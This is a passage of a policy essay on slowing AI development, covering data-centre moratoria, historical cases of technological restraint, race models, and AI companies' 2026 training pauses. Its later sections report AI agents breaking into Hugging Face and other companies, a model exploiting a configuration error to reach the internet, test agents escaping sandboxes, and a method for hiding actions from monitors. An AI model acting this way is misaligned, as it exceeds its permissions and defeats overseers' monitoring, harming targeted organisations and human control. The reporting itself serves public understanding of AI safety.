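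Concern about data centres extends well beyond supporters of a pause. Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 newly elected governors backed regulation or restrictions, and 12 of them backed bans or moratoriums (*Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026). In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley came to support a moratorium only after his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line, according to the Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). The same report describes Texas ranchers who feared for their water. Data centres were not among most voters' top concerns, but campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning them. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules.

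A national pause looks much less likely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have a bill for one, and Democrats will control both houses of Congress. But only 16 per cent of the newly elected members Data Center Watch examined, and 23 per cent of the Democrats among them, support a ban or moratorium at any level of government. Trump could also veto the bill.

### Whether a pause slows AI or moves it

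Analysts expect the new governors to slow construction, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026). The effect on AI could be much smaller. If the 158.6 GW planned in the nine states is 41 per cent of all planned capacity, about 228 GW is planned in other states, more than four times what Anthropic expected American AI to need by 2028. Many of the plans in both groups of states are speculative.

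A rough upper estimate is to suppose that the pauses remove 41 per cent of all the power American AI would otherwise have, and that nothing replaces it. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, developers reach each level of capability later by

ln(1 ÷ 0.59) ÷ ln 15 = 0.19 years, or about ten weeks

At 30-fold growth, the delay is about eight weeks. The real loss of power would be smaller, because existing data centres would keep running and some projects would move. But the delay could be longer if the pauses lasted for years and slowed the growth of computing power each year, instead of causing a single loss.

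Developers cannot always move a project easily. Texas has 88.4 GW of the planned capacity, and Lehane praises its practice of connecting projects before all the grid upgrades are finished. A developer that wants several gigawatts on one site may find few other places that can supply them as quickly. It could build abroad, as developers did in Malaysia when Singapore stopped approving data centres. The Gulf states are already planning very large sites, and American officials would have less control over a model trained there.

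### Electricity policy as a safety measure

People who fear advanced AI may still be tempted by a moratorium on data centres. Data centres are large and hard to hide, and states already have the power to refuse permits. A limit on electricity restrains reckless and careful developers alike, and it doesn't require agreement on how to test a model. With no national law to slow AI, a state pause may look like the only way to do it.

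The pause is a poor way to slow AI, mainly because the conditions for lifting it have little to do with the danger. A company that hires union labour, brings its own power and pays all its costs could meet Acton's conditions and then train any model it liked, while a hospital group that wanted a data centre for patient records could fail them. If the industry keeps its promises on electricity bills, much of the public support for a pause may disappear even though the risks from AI haven't changed.

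Refusing permits would also be badly timed. Because construction takes so long, refusals in early 2027 would mostly reduce the supply of computing power in 2029, whereas Amodei's warning in September 2026 was about the following 6 to 12 months. Developers can train the models he worries about in data centres that already exist or are nearly finished.

A shortage of power also leaves each developer to decide what to cut. It could serve fewer customers or run fewer safety experiments and still prioritise its next frontier model. As Perault fears, the richest companies would cope best, because they can pay for turbines and long contracts that start-ups can't afford. A law that applies to training itself would be a better way to limit dangerous training. Declining to subsidise power for AI is easier to justify on safety grounds than halting construction, because developers could still build at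 their own expense.

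## Whether societies have deliberately slowed technologies before

A law limiting AI training is only worth passing if governments can delay a technology that many people want to build. Technological determinists doubt that they can, because they think technology develops by its own logic, largely regardless of what anyone chooses, and society adapts to whatever arrives. If they are right, a limit on training would at most change which company or country builds advanced AI first.

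### The claim that technology is inevitable

The mildest version of this view is Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important capability that possible technology could give them. The conjecture gives no dates, and the wait can be long. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, mentions the programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s and that engineers had mostly built by 1991. Workshops in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough, so a lack of good tools doesn't explain the delay.

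The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) made the stronger claim that if history were replayed, the same inventions would probably appear in much the same order. He based this on how often inventors come up with the same thing at the same time.

The boldest recent version concerns AI itself and comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Their argument has five steps:

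1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, which limits the order in which people can invent things.
2. Once the earlier pieces exist, someone soon invents the next one, and often several people do so independently.
3. Attempts to stop a technology fail if it gives its users a quick, overwhelming advantage that nothing else can match.
4. AI that fully replaces human workers would give such an advantage.
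5. People will therefore build it, and anyone deciding what to do can only choose between helping and waiting for others.

The second step of the argument relies on cases of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Societies with no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs already had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and a standing army.

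### What simultaneous invention proves

If Hall had given up chemistry, the world would have had the same aluminium process in the same year from Héroult. An engineer who refuses to work on AI may likewise delay it very little, and so may a single company that stops. The economist Matt Clancy's survey of the research supports this for AI in particular. Independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and less so for the rest, according to Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*

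But nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. Their story shows what happens when one inventor drops out and the others are free to continue, whereas a law would apply to all of them. To show that such laws are futile, a determinist needs cases where a government tried to hold back a whole field and failed.

The second step also has many exceptions. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, according to Grace. Around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time. *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas in Verfassungsblog, describes longer delays. Weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. For centuries, nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

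AI itself has advanced quickly at some points and slowly at others. Barnett and his co-founders estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Luke Drago, who co-founded a rival kind of AI company, replies that the gap was short because people chose to hurry. Drago notes in *Technocalvinism* that Google published the design behind modern language models instead of keeping it secret, and OpenAI began with money from donors who expected no profit. Earlier choices may have slowed AI. Maas suggests that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, could have arrived decades sooner if early funding and hardware had not favoured a different approach.

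The comparison between civilisations is weak evidence about timing, because societies can develop similar tools millennia apart. People in Mesopotamia began writing more than two thousand years before anyone did in Mexico. Drago points out that the peoples of Mexico put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport.

### Whether people can change the date

A permanent ban on superintelligence could succeed only if the completion conjecture is false or research stops altogether. A slowdown requires much less, because it only has to delay superintelligence by a few months or years. Barnett and colleagues think nobody can forgo such a technology entirely, but they concede that delaying or regulating it may be possible. They oppose delay because they expect automation to bring enormous benefits, including longer lives.

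The founders' essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers who want to help accelerate the inevitable. But if engineers can bring the date forward, then it depends on what people do, and other people's decisions can also push it back. The founders could reply that speeding up takes one determined company while slowing down takes nearly everyone. That difference is real and makes delay harder, but it doesn't show that the date is fixed.

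Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* takes a middle position. He thinks policy can probably have a big effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but the major ones will tend to appear eventually in some form. Sandberg adds that the order can matter a lot even if people eventually invent everything. He sees no strong reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if vaccines had come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that European ships brought.

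Grace argues more broadly against determinism, saying that deliberate slowing is common. She lists valuable technologies where concern about safety or ethics has drastically slowed work, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and much medical research. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people tend to assume. Her list gives little detail about how this happened, and that detail matters for judging whether AI could be slowed in the same way.

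### Pauses by scientists and their funders

In July 1974, eleven American biologists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, a new method for joining genes from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new toxins, and about inserting genes from cancer-causing viruses. Paul Berg led the group, and some of the signatories had invented the method. Nobody had been harmed and no law backed the request, yet researchers everywhere appear to have complied.

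The pause on some gene-splicing experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment. In 1976 the American government turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as experiments turned up little of the danger people had feared. Genentech, one of the first companies to use gene splicing, was founded in 1976, and insulin made by its bacteria went on sale in 1982.

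This is the most encouraging case for supporters of a short AI pause. The people who understood the technology best asked for the pause and took part themselves, and they had a definite task to finish before they resumed. But only a few laboratories could do the work, and nobody was making money from it yet, whereas a pause two years later would have had to include companies with investors.

Forty years later, the American government paused some virus research. In gain-of-function experiments, researchers alter an organism to give it new abilities, and some of these experiments had made a dangerous bird flu able to spread between ferrets. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to catch.

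In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later let 10 of them continue. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of each risky proposal. President Trump ordered another funding suspension in May 2025. The government could enforce the first pause easily because researchers had to describe their experiments to get a grant. It had no such control over privately or foreign-funded research, and AI companies mostly pay for their own research.

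### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people within weeks, and most countries have since condemned or banned it. Nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human in almost thirty years, even though there is no binding worldwide treaty against it and a country might have hoped to gain by cloning its most talented people.

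Sandberg thinks the restriction on human cloning succeeded simply because very few people want a clone. The Mechanize founders similarly argue that any competitive advantage would arrive slowly, since a cloned child takes decades to grow up, and that only about one generation has passed since cloning became feasible. Human cloning was also impractical, because researchers needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, and no respectable doctor would try that with human pregnancies. Cloning is therefore good evidence that countries can arrive at the same restriction without a treaty, but weak evidence that they would do so for a technology that brings quick benefits.

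Gene editing of embryos is harder to restrict, because the tools are cheap and many clinics could use them. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and some called for a formal moratorium. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

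The norm failed to prevent the first attempt, which He Jiankui made in secret. The authorities acted only after he announced the results. The norm seems to have been better at preventing imitation, since no other scientist has publicly claimed to have done the same. But demand may be growing. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing, which they hope to offer one day to prevent inherited disease.

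The difference between stopping the first attempt and discouraging others is crucial for AI. A doctor who breaks the rules on embryos harms a few children, but the first dangerous AI system could harm people everywhere before any court learned of it.

### Nuclear power after the 1970s

The slowdown in American nuclear power lasted longer and involved far more money. It began before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, which most people associate with it. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth in electricity demand fell to less than half its earlier rate, while high interest rates and delays raised construction costs. Utilities cancelled dozens of reactors, including every one they had ordered between 1974 and the end of the decade.

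In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules, and opponents of nuclear power gained support. The commission had last approved construction of a new reactor in 1978 and did not approve another until 2012. The two reactors it approved in Georgia that year began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget.

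Regulation and protest clearly contributed, but it is hard to say how much because utilities had already lost interest for commercial reasons. France kept building reactors and soon got about three quarters of its electricity from them, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023.

Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to restrain because coal and gas could do the same job for a similar price. This is persuasive, but policy can also create substitutes. Drago points out that governments subsidised solar and wind power for years before either could compete with fossil fuels. He proposes subsidising AI that assists workers, so that companies have an alternative to AI that replaces workers.

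### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the military to destroy its stocks, without asking for anything in return. His advisers considered the weapons unreliable and saw little need for them in a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer enemies would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or keeping such weapons. It took effect in 1975 and still applies.

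The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start. A network called Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, supposedly on civilian medicine and farming, while its laboratories developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A scientist who defected in 1989 told Western officials how large the programme was, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted its existence in 1992.

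The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the equipment for making a biological weapon looks much like the equipment for making a vaccine. Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped, so they saw their own cheating as a sensible precaution. The United States kept its promise for two decades while its main rival ignored the treaty. Its nuclear arsenal made the promise easy and the Soviet cheating less dangerous. A country that stopped training frontier models would have no similar protection against a rival that secretly continued.

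Still, the treaty probably had some effect. Sandberg notes that a strong taboo seems to limit the spread of biological weapons even without enforcement. Chemical weapons are covered by a treaty with an effective inspection body. Some governments have still used them, but they could be much more widespread.

### A ban that may have cost lives

Grace argues that slowing a field takes much less understanding than steering it, because there are many more ways to hamper a project than to make it succeed. Regulators who know little about AI could therefore still slow it down. But they could just as easily restrict the wrong thing, or keep a restriction long after the reason for it has gone.

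Her own example is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that causes sore throats and, in some people, fatal heart disease. In a small trial in the 1960s, some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, the illness the researchers wanted to prevent. In the 1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration responded with a rule barring strep A from vaccines, which Grace says amounted to a ban on human trials. The agency withdrew the rule only in 2005, when strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year.

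The cost of the ban depends on two unknown numbers:

lives lost = deaths per year × share a vaccine would prevent × years the ban delayed it

If a strep A vaccine would have prevented half the deaths and the ban delayed it by ten years, 2.5 million people died as a result. The true figure could be much lower, because researchers had restarted small trials shortly before the ban ended, and twenty years later nobody had brought a vaccine to market, so the science was also difficult. But even a vaccine that prevented a tenth of the deaths would have saved 50,000 people for each year it arrived sooner.

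The strep A rule was reasonable at first, since the vaccine appeared to have harmed children. Officials made a mistake by leaving it in place while methods for making vaccines improved. An end date would have made them look at the evidence again in the 1980s. Unlike the recombinant DNA pause, the rule had no meeting at which people had to decide what came next.

### Whether the cases are chosen to fit

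People can find historical examples to support either side of the argument over whether restraint works. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, but says many of them need much more study. The cases include a Soviet plan for an early internet, which a committee rejected, and a design by the physicist Edward Teller for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

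Some of these technologies failed for ordinary reasons, such as cost and poor performance, so they are no evidence that people can resist a profitable technology. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after 1900 to buyers' belief that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries of the time held far less energy than a tank of petrol, which explains much of the decline. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous.

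The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It looks for people who could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The biologists of 1974 fit this definition fairly well, since they put off promising experiments mainly for the public's sake. Nixon largely does not, because he gave up weapons his advisers thought were of little use. American utilities do not fit it either, as they mostly cancelled reactors to avoid losing money.

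A count of known cases may also err in the other direction and be too low, because people remember weapons that appeared despite efforts to stop them and pay less attention to those nobody built. Maas adds that once a government has abandoned a technology, later observers tend to assume it would never have worked.

If a society does without a technology, determinists can also dismiss the counterexample by saying that the technology offered no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed. Drago objects that no evidence could then prove them wrong. In *No True Scotland*, Maas similarly criticizes people who dismiss surprising choices by earlier societies on the grounds that those societies were not properly technological.

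To their credit, Barnett and his co-founders name a test in advance. They argue that nuclear weapons show whether people can control a technology with no good substitute, and that many countries built them anyway. But by Maas's count, governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Only nine countries have the weapons today. Some of the others could rely on a nuclear-armed ally, which is a kind of substitute. By the founders' own test, people did not prevent nuclear weapons but did a great deal to limit their spread.

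Sandberg reduces selection bias by looking at both failed and successful restrictions. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but software spread too easily over the internet. Decades of restrictions have not eliminated recreational drugs, although they have held back scientific research on those drugs. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible equipment, few people want it, and one authority can decide and enforce, and tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in small places and have strong reasons to do so. A fairer test would take every technology that people seriously proposed to restrict in a given year, regardless of the outcome, and count how many were held back.

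### How AI compares

Five conditions recur in these cases. Restraint is easier when people can see the harm, commercial demand is weak, there are few suppliers, substitutes exist, and others can detect cheating. In the table, "yes" means that a condition favoured restraint and counts as one point, while "partly" counts as half a point.

| Technology | Visible harm | Weak demand | Few suppliers | Substitutes | Easy to detect | Score | Result |
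|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | 3 | Pause held for seven months |
| Human cloning | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | 4 | No confirmed birth |
| Embryo editing | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | No | 2 | One known offender |
| American nuclear power | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.5 | No new approvals from 1978 to 2012 |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | 2.5 | One side stopped, the other cheated |
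| Gain-of-function funding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | 4.5 | Pause held for three years |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | 2.5 | |

Frontier AI scores the same as biological weapons, and both cases that scored below 3 involved serious cheating. The scores are rough judgements by someone who already knew how the earlier cases ended, and the total gives every condition equal weight without good reason. For AI, the answers on each condition are more useful than the total.

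AI's harm has become easier to see since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack injured nobody, but Three Mile Island also did little physical harm and still helped to change American policy. Governments can also act before harm is visible if experts describe a danger convincingly. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them in battle. But waiting is generally a problem, Sandberg says, because few people know enough to care about a technology while it is new and easy to change, and by the time they do, it has powerful supporters.

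Demand is the least favorable point of comparison for slowing AI. Maas found that governments more readily gave up projects that took a long time to complete and offered no profit along the way. An AI company can sell every model it trains and use the money to train the next. Governments also want AI for their economies and armed forces, and no technology in the table combined such strong commercial demand with the hope of military advantage.

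The strongest reason to think AI could be slowed is that only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. This advantage applies at the frontier, but it doesn't last for any given level of ability. If the training compute needed to reach that level falls to a third each year, it will be a ninth of today's figure after two years and about an eightieth after four. Many more developers could then afford it. Having few suppliers therefore makes it easier to restrain the most capable models for a year or two than to withhold a particular ability from everyone for a decade.

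Substitutes exist for some uses. Grace suggests that narrower AI could still speed up medicine while developers hold back on the most dangerous kinds, and businesses could keep using the models they already have. But Barnett and colleagues make a strong case that a tool for workers is a poor substitute for a machine that does the whole job. A cleaner with better equipment can clean only one room at a time, while a company could send a thousand robots to a thousand rooms. Solar power could replace coal because both produce the same electricity, but an AI assistant doesn't replace a machine that does the whole job, because the employer also has to pay the person who uses the assistant.

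AI development is easier to detect at some stages than at others. Training a frontier model takes a huge building full of specialised equipment, as making fuel for a nuclear bomb does. The finished model, however, is a file that anyone with access can copy, like the encryption software that escaped American controls within five years. A government therefore has a much better chance of restraining AI before a model is trained than after someone releases its weights. But an observer outside a data centre can't tell what its chips are computing.

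Sandberg also observes that bans affect research and business more than the technology itself, because researchers and companies usually work in the open and want to obey the law. Frontier AI still comes from such organisations, so restraining them would slow progress even if some people ignored the rules, provided those people could not get enough computing power to catch up.

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for restraining something that powerful governments badly want. Scientists could not keep the basic physics secret, but enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, so governments could monitor the plants that made them and restrict key components. Sandberg thinks political pressure did even more to restrain nuclear weapons. AI developers don't depend on any rare mineral, and the nearest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips.

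## Whether competitors can hold back

The few companies that can train a frontier model all have rivals close behind. If the most careful company stops for a year, its customers and engineers may leave for a competitor, and a less careful company may build the dangerous model almost as soon. Many people conclude that whoever slows down merely loses, and they apply the same argument to countries. This argument holds if rivals keep racing whatever the company does, and if a company gains by racing even when the others hold back. Both conditions depend partly on how dangerous the competitors think the race is.

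### When racing stops paying

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back, and the market for advanced AI is worth 100. If they make the same choice, each expects half. If only one races, it expects 80 and the other 20. Holding back together is safe, but if either company races, there is a chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. All these numbers are invented. The table shows what each company can expect, with A's figure first, if they put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent.

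| Danger 10% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| **A races** | 72, 18 | 45, 45 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B holds back (72 instead of 50) or races (45 instead of 18), and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 45, although each would get 50 if both held back. If they estimate the danger at 50 per cent, the payoffs change.

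| Danger 50% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 50, 50 | 10, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 10 | 25, 25 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. A would now rather hold back if B does, because racing alone earns 40 instead of 50. But A would still race if B did, so each company wants to be sure of the other before it stops. The change comes where 80 × (1 − d) = 50, which is a danger d of 37.5 per cent. Above that level, A should hold back if it thinks the probability that B will do the same is greater than

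q = 0.6 × (1 − d) ÷ d

A has to be 60 per cent sure of B if the danger is 50 per cent, but only 20 per cent sure if the danger is 75 per cent.

A company that counts only its own profits would therefore race at a danger of 30 per cent, which few other people would accept. Managers who care about what a disaster would do to everyone, including themselves, will want to stop at a much lower level of danger. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of zero, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at a danger of about 2.8 per cent.

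Companies can also disagree about the danger. If B puts it at 10 per cent, B will race whatever A does. A may put it at 50 per cent, but if A knows B's estimate, it does better to race too. The least worried competitor can thus lead everyone to race, and evidence of danger slows a race most when all the competitors accept it at once.

### Racing to the Precipice

Companies must also decide how much care to take while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking less care. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success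 at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Reducing safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the team had a 1-in-n chance of winning anyway, so the cut costs it ε ÷ n in extra risk. The gain and the cost balance when

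s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the result is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
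|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. A wider range of skill does too, because cutting corners then gives less of an advantage. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill varies widely and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams cut corners in that situation and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

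Surprisingly, knowledge of capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its own capability or its rivals' must consider that it may be ahead and able to win safely. Once it learns that it is weak, it has less reason to be careful. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be careful when the next team is far behind but cuts safety when the gap is small. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as either kind of knowledge. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and skill varies little, as in the last row of the table.

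The model leaves out much of what companies do. Its teams choose once, cannot make agreements and cannot stop after a warning. The only knowledge it considers is about teams' capabilities. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI also complains of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. Knowing those standards could help companies trust each other enough to hold back. OpenAI's plan to publish its progress on perplexity is riskier, because it would show rivals how close they are. The extra risk may be small, since companies can already test each other's released models.

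### A pledge that did not last

Competitive pressure was already visible in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own releases, and he was about to close an investment that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He still ordered more tests. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relied on Bloomberg's reporting, they took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared. Amodei called the decision painful, even though the delay was short.

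Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic matched safeguards to a model's capabilities. If the safeguards for a dangerous model were not ready, the company had to take temporary measures, such as weakening the model or postponing its release. It had also pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

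The old pledge committed Anthropic to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Under the new policy, it would hold back only when doing so would not put it at too great a disadvantage. A company that fears the technology but doesn't trust its rivals would behave this way in an assurance game, so the change does not prove that Anthropic had stopped worrying. It does show that a voluntary pledge provides little reassurance, because the company could withdraw it as soon as keeping it looked like a disadvantage.

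In June Anthropic called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. It said that all the leading laboratories would have to join a pause and show credibly that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The day before Anthropic's call, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should decide the rules, not companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

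### What companies stopped in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face led to the first training pauses. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Two weeks after that announcement, Anthropic became the second leading developer to disclose a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic's pause followed incidents of its own, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

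| Company and date | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release; its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Other research, and preparations to release GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Other training and sales of existing models |
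| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security tests that used AI agents |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date given | Work on other models, once training resumed |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |

OpenAI's September pause covered the most activities. It began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes and found that they could escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no easy route an agent could use without its monitors detecting it. The agents also found a previously unknown flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, according to The Straits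 Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and barred internet access during frontier training.

So even 11 days produced useful security work, though they were too short for much alignment research, and outsiders could not check all the repairs. METR and Redwood Research had found a method that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

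OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not say so until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of the work. For three weeks, a rival willing to hold back for as long as OpenAI did could not have known from OpenAI's public statements that the pause had ended. A company that wants others to match its pause would have to announce the end as promptly as the start.

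GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a company giving up a product it could have sold. OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But OpenAI had begun releasing the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, only that month, so it still had a new product to offer.

Anthropic's delay in November differs from the others because no incident forced it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company mainly wanted time to protect its model's weights from theft and improve its alignment work. Anthropic also promised an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable ones. The delay goes further than Anthropic's policy of February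 seems to require, since Amodei says the leading American companies are close together.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Other companies kept releasing models. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August, and Musk's AI company released Grok 4.6 two days later. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, but restricted access at first, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's pause and ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

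These releases are weak evidence that anyone sped up to exploit a rival's pause, because companies had trained most or all of those models beforehand. At least one other company, Meta, delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, although he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

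Google and Meta had also had incidents. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and that Meta's Muse hacked an outside company during another test. Google disclosed its incident only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Companies that hide such incidents leave their competitors thinking the race is safer than it is, which makes those competitors more likely to keep racing.

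Amodei hopes that companies will copy each other's good practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says rivals almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. When he announced the promise to admit outside evaluators, OpenAI agreed to match it the same day. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping work. Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that in doing so Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its best practices are still far from good enough.

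Events in 2026 count against the claim that any company that stops will be ruined. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to destroy the company. No company has yet paused long enough for a competitor to overtake it.

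### Whether the leaders want to protect their lead

Amodei and Altman run companies that might profit from a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), first published by The Conversation, suggests several ways this could happen. Voluntary restraint might put off stricter laws, such as a proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller and Chinese companies from catching up. A pause could let the leading companies earn back what they have spent on existing models, and would give them a respectable explanation if progress was about to stall anyway.

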